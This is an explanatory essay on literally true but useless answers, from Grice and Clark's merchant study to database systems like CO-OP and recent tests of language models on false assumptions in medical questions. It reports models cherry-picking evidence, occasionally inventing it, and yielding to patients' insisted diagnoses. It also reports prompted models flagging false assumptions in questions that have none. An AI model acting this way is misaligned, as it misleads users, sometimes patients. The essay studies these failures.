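# Technically true but useless answers: what happens when an AI reads questions literally

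## What makes an answer literally true and still useless

Answering "yes" to "can you tell me the time?" can be literally true and fit the question, but it is useless because the asker still does not know the time. Philosophers and linguists have studied such answers since at least the 1970s, mostly to explain how people avoid them. Computer scientists studied them because a program that only looks things up in a database easily produces them. *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals* (Cheikes, 1992) reviewed more than a decade of work on that problem and separated the "direct answer", the information literally requested, from responses that add to it, replace it or serve one of the questioner's goals.

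A literally true but useless answer meets three conditions. It is true, it is literal, and it leaves the asker no better placed to achieve their purpose. A literal answer satisfies the wording of the question, whether or not it serves the reason for asking. The purpose is whatever the asker wants to decide, do or understand with the answer. The first two conditions are fairly easy to check, but "no better placed" is vaguer and needs a definition that an outsider could apply.

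### What an answer is worth

The linguist van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, supplies one from decision theory. On this account people ask questions because the answers help them settle a choice. A choice has three ingredients: the actions open to the asker, how likely the asker thinks each possible state of the world is, and how good or bad each action would turn out to be in each state. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives the expected payoff of an action, and a sensible asker takes the action with the highest one. The worth of an answer is then a difference:

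value of an answer = expected payoff of the best action after hearing it − expected payoff of the best action without it

Suppose the asker is deciding whether to run for a train, and there is an even chance that there is still time to catch it. Running is worth 10 if there is time and −4 if there is not. Staying put is worth 0 either way.

| | Still time (1/2) | Too late (1/2) | Expected payoff |
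|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no answer, the best choice is to run without knowing the time, which is worth 3. Someone who knows the time runs only when there is a train to catch, and gets 10 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, an average of 5. Knowing the time is therefore worth 2. After "yes", the chances are still even and the best choice is still to run, which is worth the same 3, so the answer is worth 0.

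That 2 is an average over both possible times. "You have plenty of time" raises the best expected payoff from 3 to 10, a gain of 7. "It left a minute ago" lowers it from 3 to 0, a loss of 3, even though it saves the asker a pointless run. Van Rooy also discusses a measure that compares the new best action with the one the asker would otherwise have taken. By that measure the bad news scores 4 and the good news scores 0, since the asker was going to run anyway. Averaged over the possible replies, the two measures always agree (here both come to 2), and the average is never negative. It is zero when no reply could change the asker's choice. A fair test therefore considers what the respondent would have said in each case, because a passer-by who says "yes" whatever the clock shows contributes nothing.

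"Yes" doesn't help the asker choose between running and staying, but the asker does learn from it that this person can tell the time. An asker with a minute to spare can use that by asking again, so the useless answer leads to one extra question. An asker who is already late loses the full 2.

People often ask questions because they want to know the answer, without having to choose between two actions. Van Rooy points out that the usual measures of information, such as the reduction of entropy (a measure of uncertainty), are special cases of the same formula for an asker who cares only about the truth. Outside textbook examples, nobody has the payoffs written down, so the formula mainly helps define "useless" and compare answers.

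The same answer can help one asker and fail another. For many people, "Muhammad Ali" adequately answers the question "Who is Cassius Clay?" But van Rooy imagines someone who sees two men, knows that one of them is Clay, and has never heard the name Ali. The answer is true but doesn't tell this person which man is Clay, whereas pointing at him would.

Completeness doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Suppose someone choosing whether to walk to the station or the palace asks where to buy an Italian newspaper. "At the station, at least" leaves open whether the palace sells them too, but it is enough to decide where to go. A full list of sellers would take more effort to digest and wouldn't change the decision. Van Rooy takes the general result from a 1953 theorem by Blackwell. One question is at least as detailed as another exactly when knowing its answer is worth at least as much in every possible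 decision. The extra detail may still be worth nothing in any single decision, so the wording of an answer isn't enough to determine how useful it is.

### Why listeners expect more than literal truth

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) offers one explanation of why a bare "yes" comes across as a joke or a snub. The philosopher Grice argued that conversation is normally a joint effort in which people expect one another to follow a cooperative principle: contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. Under this principle he placed several maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and the maxim of relation is to "be relevant". Truthfulness is only one of the maxims, so a respondent who attends to truth alone ignores the rest.

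Grice thought the same expectations govern practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth would be useful later. In conversation, these expectations let a listener infer more than the words of a remark literally mean. A driver who has run out of petrol and is told there is a garage round the corner concludes that it may well be open, since the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. People who ask a question without stating their purpose likewise expect the other person to work it out.

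In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, the psychologist Clark (1979) tested such questions by telephoning merchants. He gives a logical reason why "it's six" is enough of an answer to "Can you tell me the time?" and "yes, I can" is not. Giving the time entails being able to give it, so "it's six" answers both the literal question and the request. "Yes, I can" doesn't tell the asker the time. Clark reasons that someone who stops there either took the question to be only about ability or was being deliberately uncooperative, though the asker can't tell which from the words alone.

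Grice's account is weakest on relevance. Grice admitted that the short maxim hides hard problems about what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. Van Rooy (2003), in *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange*, finds the maxim's wording disappointing and the theory's key notions far too vague, and proposes measuring relevance against the asker's decision. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since the cooperative principle explains why people expect a useful answer and Van Rooy's proposal offers a way to measure whether they got one.

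### False, withheld, padded and misleading answers

A false answer can do more damage than a useless one. An asker who is told "there's still time" after the train has left will run for it and end up with a payoff of −4. The answer "yes" leaves the asker facing the same gamble as before.

In *Bronston v. United States*, a 1973 perjury case, Chief Justice Burger discussed a trial judge's example of a witness who entered a shop 50 times in one day but said five when a lawyer asked how many times. The trial judge called this technically true, since anyone who went in 50 times also went in five times. Burger doubted that, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it is meant to answer, and this question was about the total. That seems right. An understated count is a false answer, so the definition above does not cover it.

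Refusals differ in another way, since they do not answer the question. Grice calls this opting out, as when a speaker says that their lips are sealed. The asker still has no useful answer but knows it, and can try someone else. The same is true of "Sorry, I don't know", which Clark classes as a cooperative response, although not the one the asker expected. An honest "no, I can't" from someone without a watch is harder to classify. It is true, fits the wording, and does not give the time, so it meets all three conditions unless there is someone else to ask, yet the respondent had nothing better to offer. Similarly, Grice describes a traveller planning a holiday in France who asks where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in the South of France". The traveller needs more than that, but the respondent presumably knows no more and could only guess. An answer is worth worrying about when the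 respondent, or the system, had a better one available.

Padding makes the useful part of an answer hard to find. Grice has a maxim against that too ("be brief"), but he thought long-windedness deserved milder criticism than saying something one believes to be false. Padding is easy to confuse with overinformativeness, which means giving more than the wording of the question requires. By that standard, "yes, it's six" is an overinformative answer to "can you tell me the time?", but it is what the asker wanted. A system that trims every answer to what the wording requires will cut the useful part along with the filler.

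Answers that are true but useless are hardest to distinguish from misleading ones. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not" a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, which was accurate in the present tense because the relationship had ended months before. Samuel Bronston, the film producer in the perjury case, did something similar at a bankruptcy hearing in 1966. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston truthfully replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. He did not mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court thought he might well have been evasive on purpose, but overturned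 his conviction because nothing he had said was false.

In principle, a useless answer leaves the asker's beliefs about the same, while a paltering one leaves the asker believing something false. In practice, a cooperative listener can draw a false conclusion from a merely literal answer without anyone intending it. Suppose someone asks how many students failed a course last spring and hears "none", which is true because the course did not run. The asker will naturally conclude that everybody passed. This isn't paltering, because nobody meant to deceive, but the asker is now worse off than someone who asks about the time and hears only "yes". Measurements of how often trained models mislead people are therefore relevant to useless answers too.

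### When the literal answer is the right one

Sometimes the literal answer is the one the asker wants, so a definition of useless answers should not include every literal one. In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, Allen and Perrault describe a parent who is leaving a child at a train station and asks "do you know when the train leaves?", expecting a yes or a no. The parent may already know the departure time, and is checking that the child knows it before leaving. The formula gives "yes" a positive value here, assuming that a "no" would have kept the parent there a little longer. The child could also have proved it by giving the departure time, but the parent did not need that.

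A stranger at the information desk might use the same words to find out when to be on the platform, and "yes" would be useless to them. Allen and Perrault add that the two readings also call for different replies from a respondent who doesn't know the departure time. A plain "no" is enough if the question is about what the respondent knows, but if it is a request for the time, the respondent should also give a reason for not providing it.

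Some lawyers teach witnesses to answer literally in depositions, where a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. According to the law firm AZA's *Executive Depositions Tips, Part 1*, a witness asked whether they know the time should say "yes". Saying "10:15" is a mistake because it answers what the lawyer presumably meant to ask. *Reinventing Witness Preparation* (2015), an article from another firm, Nutter, challenges the standard training, under which a witness asked whether they were at Grand Central Station on Tuesday should say "no" and not add that they were there on Wednesday.

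These answers are right for the witness but may be useless to the lawyer, so they don't contradict a definition that measures an answer's value to the asker. They lack the cooperation that Grice assumed. Van Rooy objects more generally that speakers have their own goals in a conversation, which coincide only in special cases.

Courts can tolerate literal answers because the questioner is a professional who can ask again. Burger put the burden on the questioner and remarked that one more question would have cleared up Bronston's reply. That defence works only if the questioner notices that something is missing. Bronston's answer was about the wrong account holder, which ought to alert a careful lawyer. The witness who says "five times" gives an answer of the right form, and Burger conceded that nothing in it would warn the questioner. Literal answers have the right form by definition. The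 gap is still obvious when the answer to "can you tell me the time?" is "yes", but someone told that no students failed has no reason to ask a second question.

### Machines that answer questions

An oracle AI is an AI system designed only to answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes this restriction as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI. A literal objective is a training goal or scoring rule that checks an answer only against the wording of the question, so a literally true "yes" earns full marks.

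Cheikes complained that researchers had modelled helpful responses one pattern at a time without asking what made them cooperative. Useless answers also fall into patterns, four main ones, but the train calculation applies to all of them. Answering "yes" to an indirect request, which is a request made by asking something else, treats it as a question about ability. A correct "none" can leave a false assumption standing, as with the course that never ran. An answer can leave out the one item the asker could have used, as the witness who was at Grand Central on Wednesday does on purpose. And an answer can have the wrong granularity, meaning that it is too fine or too coarse. If a flight attendant asks a passenger stepping off a plane whether she knows where she is, "Helsinki" will do. In van Rooy's companion case, the passenger is getting out of a taxi, and "Helsinki" is too coarse to assure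 the driver that she knows.

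## Answering "yes" to "can you tell me the time?"

Someone who asks "can you tell me the time?" requests the time by asking a literal question about ability. Clark treats the two meanings as a chain in which the request depends on the question. Some chains are longer. A parent who asks "haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" uses the question to assert that the child has forgotten, uses that assertion to convey that the parent wants the room cleaned now, and so requests that the child clean it.

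Under Clark's minimum move rule, a cooperative reply must at least answer the last meaning in the chain, so "yes, I can" is not enough. "It's six" is enough because it covers both meanings. The same logic explains why "yes, I can, it's six" sounds normal but "it's six, yes, I can" sounds odd, since "yes, I can" adds nothing once the asker has the time.

The rule sets a minimum, which is not always enough. Suppose someone asks "can you remember who was asking something about Ben?" and wants to know both who asked and what they asked. The reply "Where Ben was" answers the last meaning but leaves out who asked. A reply also doesn't have to be in words, since someone asked to lend a dollar can just reach for their wallet.

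### What 950 merchants said

To find out how people reply, Clark had a 23-year-old woman telephone 950 businesses around San Francisco in five experiments. She said "hi", asked one question, wrote down the reply, and never called the same business twice. Clark then sorted the replies into answers to the literal question alone, answers followed by the requested information, and the information alone.

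In one experiment about closing times, 30 small shops heard each wording. When asked "could you tell me what time you close tonight?", none gave a bare answer or even began with "yes". When asked "do you close before seven tonight?", four shops (13%) gave a bare answer, and another 57% answered and then added the closing time. The gap was wider among liquor merchants. None of the 100 who were asked "could you tell me the price" of a bottle of whiskey gave a bare answer, but 22% of another 100 did when asked whether the bottle cost more than $5 or $6.

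Across the experiments, bare answers ranged from none to nearly all:

| Question | Who heard it | Bare "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 30 shops | 0% |
| Could you tell me the price of this whiskey? | 100 liquor merchants | 0% |
| Could you tell me the time you close tonight? | 50 liquor merchants | 2% |
| Are you able to tell me the interest on your savings account? | 50 bank clerks | 4% |
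| Do you close before seven tonight? | 30 shops | 13% |
| Does this whiskey cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 100 liquor merchants | 22% |
| Do you accept credit cards? | 45 restaurants that did | 44% |
| Do you accept Master Charge cards? | 32 restaurants that did | 94% |

Clark also reports a count by Munro, who approached 61 students on the UCLA campus and asked them for the time with a question beginning "can you tell me". Thirty-one answered both the literal question and the request, as in "yes, it's six". The rest of the usable replies gave only the time, and nobody stopped at "yes". Across eight questions that began "can you tell me" or "could you tell me", Clark counts 363 people, and only one, a liquor merchant asked about closing time, answered with just "yes".

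People almost never stop at the literal answer, but there is evidence that they still notice the literal question. "Can you tell me the time?" could have lost its literal meaning, as "How do you do?" did when it changed from a question about someone's health to a greeting. But half of Munro's students also answered the question about ability. In *Polite responses to polite requests*, Clark and Schunk (1980) had 30 students rate the politeness of different ways of asking for the same kind of information, from 1 (very polite) to 7 (very impolite). Requests that literally asked permission, such as "may I ask you where Jordan Hall is?", averaged 2.16. "Shouldn't you tell me where Jordan Hall is?", which literally suggests that the listener has failed in a duty, averaged 5.77. The ratings should have been the same if only the request mattered.

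Clark and Schunk think it possible but unlikely that people simply learn how polite each phrase is without working it out from the literal meaning, since the ratings follow the literal meanings so closely. They also found that people judge "yes, I can, it's up the street" more polite than "it's up the street", which fits the difference between Munro's students and the people Clark's caller reached by telephone. On the telephone, no more than 16% answered the literal part of a "can you tell me" or "could you tell me" question. Saying "yes" therefore makes a reply more polite, provided the answer follows.

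### When a bare "yes" is reasonable

In Clark's explanation, a listener judges how likely it is that the asker means the literal question seriously (*q*) and how likely it is that the asker means to make the request at all (*r*). Someone who has been reading out square roots from a table will treat "now can you tell me the square root of 10?" as a polite way of asking for the next one, but someone sitting in an armchair with a newspaper may well take the part about ability seriously, because they might not know the answer.

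In Clark's model, the listener answers the literal question with probability *q*. After answering it, the listener goes on to grant the request with probability *r*. A listener who skips the literal question always grants the request, since silence isn't an option. The three kinds of reply then have these probabilities:

bare answer = *q* × (1 − *r*)

answer plus information = *q* × *r*

information alone = 1 − *q*

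For "do you close before seven tonight?", Clark estimates *q* at 0.72 and *r* at 0.81, which gives 0.72 × 0.19, or about 14% bare answers. He worked out both values from the replies themselves, so this doesn't test the model. But it does show that a bare answer requires the listener to take the literal question seriously and also doubt that there is a request behind it. For "could you tell me what time you close tonight?", *q* was zero, so the same calculation gives no bare answers.

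Clark identifies six cues that listeners use to make these judgements:

- whether people commonly make requests by this means, such as by asking about ability
- whether the wording is the usual one ("can you" rather than "are you able to")
- markers such as "please"
- how fully the words spell out the request
- how obvious the literal answer is
- what the asker seems to be trying to achieve

Conventional wording is hard to study on its own. "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" is a standard way of asking, but it also spells out the request and has an obvious literal answer. The bank clerks provide the cleanest comparison, because "can you tell me" and "are you able to tell me" mean the same thing and differ only in how common they are. When asked "can you", 16% of the clerks answered the literal question, compared with 34% for "are you able to". Almost all of them went on to give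 the interest rate. Adding "please" to "can you" lowered the figure from 16% to 8%, though a difference that small could be chance.

Some merchants responded to a conventional request without paying much attention to its literal meaning. Seven merchants answered the literal part of "would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?", and six of them said yes, which literally means they would mind. They then told the caller when they closed. Clark suggests they were answering the unspoken question "will you tell me?"

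The evidence on obviousness is weaker. Everybody knows that a shopkeeper can say when the shop closes, so a caller who asks whether they can must want something else. It is less certain that a shopkeeper can quote a price from memory. As expected, liquor merchants answered the literal question more often when asked whether they could tell the caller a price (16% of usable replies) than when asked about closing time (8%). But the difference was only marginally significant, and ten of the 15 merchants who said "yes" or "sure" to the price request then left the telephone to look it up, so they may just have been letting the caller know that they had heard.

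The restaurants' answers depended heavily on the caller's apparent goal. A caller who asks about Master Charge probably has that card, so "yes" tells her what she needs to know, and 94% of the restaurants that accepted the card said only that. A caller who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" seems to have several and to want to know which will work, and only 10% of restaurants answered her with a bare "yes". In Grice's terms, a bare "yes" to this general question would also imply that the restaurant took all the major cards. Every restaurant that took only one card named it, compared with 60% of those that took all five.

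Clark also tried stating the goal outright. The caller told some liquor merchants "I've got $5 to spend" before asking whether the whiskey cost more than $5. A plain "yes" would have been enough, yet only 32% gave a bare answer, compared with 28% when she had said only that she wanted to buy some bourbon. Two thirds gave the price anyway. The merchants may have been more forthcoming than strangers in the street because they were talking to a possible customer.

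Nearly every restaurant answered "yes" to "do you accept Master Charge?", but only one person in 363 gave that answer to "can you tell me the time?" A system that answers "yes" to both questions therefore responds as most people did only to the first.

### What assistants and chat models do

Computer scientists were working on this failure at the same time as Clark. Allen and Perrault built their account of indirect requests into a program that played a clerk at a railway information booth. In their example, a traveller asks "do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The program starts from the literal goal, finding out whether the clerk knows, and infers that the traveller wants the clerk to know, then that the traveller wants the clerk to pass the information on, and finally that the traveller wants to know the departure time. It replies "Yes, at 3:15". The program also gives a lower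 rating to any interpretation in which people try to bring about something they believe is already the case, which is close to Clark's cue about obvious answers. A traveller who is sure that the clerk knows the timetable has no reason to ask about that.

In a later experiment, reported in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) asked 49 people to give three orders to a small wheeled robot, which served either as a waiter or as a machine for knocking down towers of cans. An operator in a nearby room controlled it. For roughly half of the participants, the robot took every indirect request literally. To "could you bring me a salad?" it replied "Yes, I am able to do that" and asked for the order again. People with the literal robot needed a median of six utterances to finish, compared with four for people whose robot understood them. In one restaurant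 session, the customer made ten complete but unsuccessful requests for a water before one worked: "my order is water".

As in the train example, the asker has to ask again, and must keep rephrasing until a wording works. The researchers scripted the failure, so the experiment measures its effects, not how often it happens with real machines. The tasks were also short, and people might learn to avoid indirect requests over time. Afterwards, seven participants, all of whom had used the literal robot, said they would be more direct if they did the experiment again.

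The most direct test of this in commercial voice assistants is small and informal. In *Indirect Speech Acts with AI Assistants*, a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, Špiranec (2022) reworded five commands to Google Assistant as questions and statements. "Can you play a song by" a well-known artist generally produced music, as did "are you able to" and even "do you have the ability to". The assistant failed on some other requests, but not by answering with a bare "yes". It usually ran a web search instead. "Are you able to open Instagram?" got an explanation of how to open Instagram, and "is it within the power of your ability to show me the weather?" led to a search about controlling the weather. Špiranec gives no rates, and the assistants of 2022 are a poor guide to those of 2026.

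No one appears to have published a count of how often current voice assistants or chat models answer such requests with a bare "yes" or "yes, I can". Recent studies address related questions. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that most models' mistakes came from confusing direct and indirect meanings, but it used multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the wrong option might still reply sensibly in conversation. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) measured interpretations and users' ratings of replies.

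*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Requests for a task phrased as questions, such as "can you translate this song?", made up 83 of 977 requests and questions in 2023 (about 8.5%) and 51 of 984 in 2025 (about 5%). Even at the 2025 rate, such requests are common enough that a low rate of replies of just "yes" would affect many people.

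Changes in how these users worded their requests weakly suggest that bare replies are uncommon. People who had met the literal robot planned to give it plainer commands. Among ChatGPT users, the share of direct commands instead fell from 34% to 28%, while fragments such as "to English" and pasted text with no instruction became more common. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to expect the system to work out what they want. But the two samples may come from different kinds of users, and people probably share their more successful conversations, so an exchange that ended at "yes, I can" would be less likely to appear.

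A researcher could count literal answers properly and fairly easily by putting the same requests to several systems, in conventional and less conventional wordings, and recording whether each system gives the help. The researcher would need to judge some replies that begin with "yes" carefully. If a user asks "can you translate this?" and forgets to attach the text, "yes, please paste it in" is a sensible reply. Clark made the same allowance for merchants who said "sure, just a moment" and went to check the price.

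## Answering "none" when the question rests on a false assumption

Someone asks a university database how many students took CS101 in 1979 and gets the answer "none". As with the earlier question about failed students, the answer is true because the course did not run. The answer would also be "none" if the course had run and nobody had signed up, so the asker can't tell which happened. In *Is question answering a rational task?*, Spärck Jones (2003) recalls this as one of the unexpected problems that appeared when companies tried to sell programs for questioning databases in ordinary English.

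Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, imagines a user who asks which students got an F in a course called CIS500 in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and it answers zero. The user learns that the course wasn't given only after thinking to ask. Kaplan called this stonewalling, meaning narrow, correct replies that ignore the asker's larger goals and mistaken beliefs.

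The first reply also strengthens the mistake. Kaplan argues that people normally ask a question only if they think it has more than one possible answer. Someone who knew that CIS500 had not run would already know that nobody failed it, so asking the question shows that the asker believes it ran. A cooperative respondent can notice this belief and correct it, so the asker takes the lack of a correction as confirmation that the course ran.

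The asker's wrong conclusion depends on how they worded the question. If they ask who failed a course and hear "no one", the course looks easy. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) gives a version in which the student asks who passed, hears "no one", and may decide that the course is very hard.

### Questions with one true answer left

Some questions rest on an assumption that every direct answer shares. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" assumes that John has weekly lessons, and so does any reply that names a day. If he has no weekly lessons, no direct answer is true. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition.

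"Did Sandy pass the prelims?" assumes Sandy took the exams. "Yes" implies that too, but "no" is true whether Sandy failed them or never turned up. Kaplan calls an assumption a presumption if all but one of the direct answers imply it. When a presumption is false, the remaining answer, typically "no", "none" or "zero", is still true. A system that checks its answers only for truth will not rule it out. The question about CIS500 works the same way, since naming any student would imply the course had run.

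A reply that corrects the false assumption can still answer the question. In another of Kaplan's examples, a shopper asks which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, but no department sells knives. "None" is true, but so is "No departments sell knives", which also lets the shopper infer the "none" and saves them from asking about knives next.

### How CO-OP finds the false assumption

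Kaplan built a program, CO-OP, that gives the second kind of reply. He described a pilot version in 1978 and returned to the system in a longer account in 1982. It treats a question as a set of things that the asker wants to narrow down, and works in four steps:

1. Represent the question as linked sets. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" becomes a chain of four: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics.
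2. Search the database for the whole chain. If any students turn up, list them and stop.
3. If the result is empty, search for each smaller connected part of the chain separately.
4. Report the smallest part that is empty.

Suppose the database has a linguistics department and plenty of students with Fs, but no linguistics courses. The full question finds nobody, so CO-OP tries the nine smaller parts:

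| Part of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Students | Found |
| Fs | Found |
| Courses | Found |
| Linguistics | Found |
| Students who got Fs | Found |
| Fs in courses | Found |
| Linguistics courses | Empty |
| Students who got Fs in courses | Found |
| Fs in Linguistics courses | Empty |

There are no Fs in linguistics courses because there are no linguistics courses. CO-OP responds to the smallest part of the question that matches nothing, so it replies "I don't know of any Linguistics courses." If the courses had run and everyone had passed, that part would have been "Fs in Linguistics courses", and the asker could have correctly concluded that nobody failed.

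Four sets have 14 smaller combinations, but CO-OP can skip five of them because their sets are not connected. Students and Linguistics, for example, have no direct link in this question, so the pair can be empty only if one of its members is, and CO-OP tests the members anyway. Gaasterland and colleagues credit Janas, another researcher, with working out how much this shortcut saves. For a chain of ten sets, it cuts 1,022 combinations to 54. It saves much less for queries of other shapes, and in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the length of the query. But CO-OP runs the extra searches only after an empty result, so a question with matching results takes no longer than before.

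CO-OP ran on a real database of research projects and their sponsors at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. In a sample session, Kaplan plays a department head looking for money and asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage. The system replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage. Later the department head asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. CO-OP finds no matching projects and no false assumption in the question, so it gives a plain negative answer and lists what NASA does sponsor.

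The method needs only the structure of the question, the database, and a dictionary that links English words to the database's records. It contains no facts about universities or research funding, so Kaplan could move it to a new database without changing how it looks for assumptions.

### Assumptions that the wording does not express

That economy also limits what CO-OP can catch. Gaasterland and colleagues give the question "Which professors take CMSC 620?" The database contains both professors and the course, so no smaller part of the question is empty. CO-OP therefore finds nothing to correct and answers "none". The asker wrongly assumes that professors take courses, when they teach them. In 1980, Mays caught mistakes like this by consulting the database's description of who can do what. Other mistakes need general knowledge. Someone who asks where a whale's gills are probably thinks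 that whales are fish, and McCoy built a system to correct that kind of error.

CO-OP also misses false beliefs when a search succeeds, because only an empty result triggers its checks. For example, someone who believes that most associate professors have tenure might ask whether Sam is an associate professor. If Sam is one but doesn't have tenure, answering only "yes" encourages the asker to conclude that he does. To add "but he doesn't have tenure", a system has to guess what the asker believes.

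Researchers did a good deal of work on these problems. Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, list several projects at Pennsylvania alone, and suggest that correcting a misconception may sometimes matter more than answering the question. Corella and Lewison (2009), in *A Brief Overview of Cooperative Answering*, found that most of the work had stayed in universities, although the US register of clinical trials did respond to a failed search by suggesting broader ones that would succeed.

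### What language models do with false assumptions

A chat model usually has no complete table to search, so it can't rely on an empty result to reveal a false assumption. It has to judge from its training or a web search whether the assumption is true. Its reply can also take any form, which makes two different failures possible.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both failures. In one example, a user whose smart ring has shown a resting heart rate of 20 beats a minute asks about calling a doctor. The model wrongly assumes the reading is real and suggests the emergency room, whereas a doctor points out that anyone with that heart rate would be unresponsive. In the other, someone who has just found a small bump under their armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. The model lists chemotherapy and radiation, which do treat lymphoma, but nobody has diagnosed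 it and the bump is more likely to be a minor skin irritation. Only this second reply is literally true but useless, though most tests count the two failures together.

False assumptions are common enough to matter. They appeared in 25% of the questions in CREPE, a 2022 test set drawn from a Reddit forum. The best available figure for chatbots is lower, at about 13%. It comes from 100 questions from real chatbot conversations that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read for *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 21%.

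The best-known medical test is much harder than everyday use. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 myths about cancer and used language models to turn them into patients' questions. They kept questions whose false assumptions GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to correct. Cancer doctors then checked these, leaving 585. One question is about an uncle with colorectal cancer who believes he will need a colostomy bag for life, although many patients don't need a permanent one. The questioner wants advice on handling social situations with the bag.

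GPT-5 fully corrected the assumption in 42.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0%. GPT-4o did so in only 5.8%, but it was at a disadvantage because it helped to select the questions. The scoring doesn't show what the models did the rest of the time. If neither answer corrects the uncle, one that gives sound advice about social life with a colostomy bag gets the same lowest mark as one that falsely says the bag is permanent.

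There is some evidence that models can give good answers overall and still leave false assumptions uncorrected. Before building the test, Zhu and colleagues had three cancer doctors rate replies to 25 questions from a patient support site without knowing who had written them. The best model averaged 4.13 out of 5, and the site's social workers averaged 3.20. But the doctors noticed that the models often answered without correcting a patient's misunderstanding.

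GPT-5 does much better on questions that nobody selected for difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used 2,437 conversations from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients ask doctors questions. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected around 85% of false assumptions in the opening questions, but within two follow-ups they were correcting only about half. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors' answers and found that much of the decline came from the models building on their own earlier mistakes. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), another paper on the same conversations, reports that this check covered 238 of them. Patients may also build on their own mistakes. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026) found that whether a question contains a false assumption depends heavily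 on how mistaken the preceding questions were.

Sambara and colleagues come closest to separating the two failures. They took 1,103 AskDocs questions in which a doctor had addressed a false assumption instead of answering as asked. They scored models' replies on whether they corrected the assumption and, separately, on whether they still answered in a way that went along with it. In one case, a 67-year-old woman on insulin with a red, injured toe asked how to take out a splinter, when she needed to be seen in person. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it. The study found this pattern often, including in models that had recognized the problem. Correcting an assumption is not enough if the rest of the answer still relies on it. However, the second score counts true and false answers together, so it doesn't show how many replies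 were literally true.

How firmly the user states the assumption also matters. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) phrased each of about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. Models that reason at length before replying were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the same models without that step. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. The 26% to 42% range is the better guide here, because a demand for an article is hardly an ordinary question.

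The researchers also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 43% of these, the models had picked out supporting evidence, left out evidence against the claim or misrepresented the facts. The first two can produce a reply in which every sentence is true. The models invented evidence in around 12%.

These tests do not include the strongest models of late 2026. The newest results concern a related problem, in which patients openly state a belief about their diagnosis and keep insisting on it. In *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), three rounds of this significantly changed the diagnostic accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis, it did so at the first objection 70.5% of the time. Newer models can evidently still be swayed by what a patient believes, though they may find an unstated assumption in a question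 easier or harder to handle than an openly stated belief.

### The cost of challenging every assumption

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to watch for false assumptions. Zhu and colleagues tried this with automatically refined instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correction rate rose from 41% to at least 80%. But the instructions also led Gemini to see false assumptions in about a third of the questions that had none, and GPT-4o in 41% of them. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the 150 questions used to measure it were ones in which a model had already wrongly seen a false assumption.

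Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across four test sets, and traced it to the checking step. Much like CO-OP, many current methods extract the assumptions from a question, check each one, then write the reply. CO-OP can check its database to see whether a set is empty, but a language model has to judge each assumption itself, and it tends to reject whatever it cannot confirm. Given assumptions from Cancer-Myth one at a time, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones, and web search barely changed either number.

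If 13% of questions contain a false assumption, a method has to gain almost seven points on those questions to make up for each point it loses on the others. By that measure, Wang and colleagues found that just asking the model the question worked best. Their calculation treats needless and missed corrections as equally bad, which seems wrong for medicine. One Cancer-Myth question comes from someone whose mother has advanced lymphoma and has heard from companions that nobody will treat it. Some advanced lymphomas are curable. A needless correction might confuse or annoy the family, but a missed one could lead to the mother going without treatment.

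## Leaving out the one relevant item

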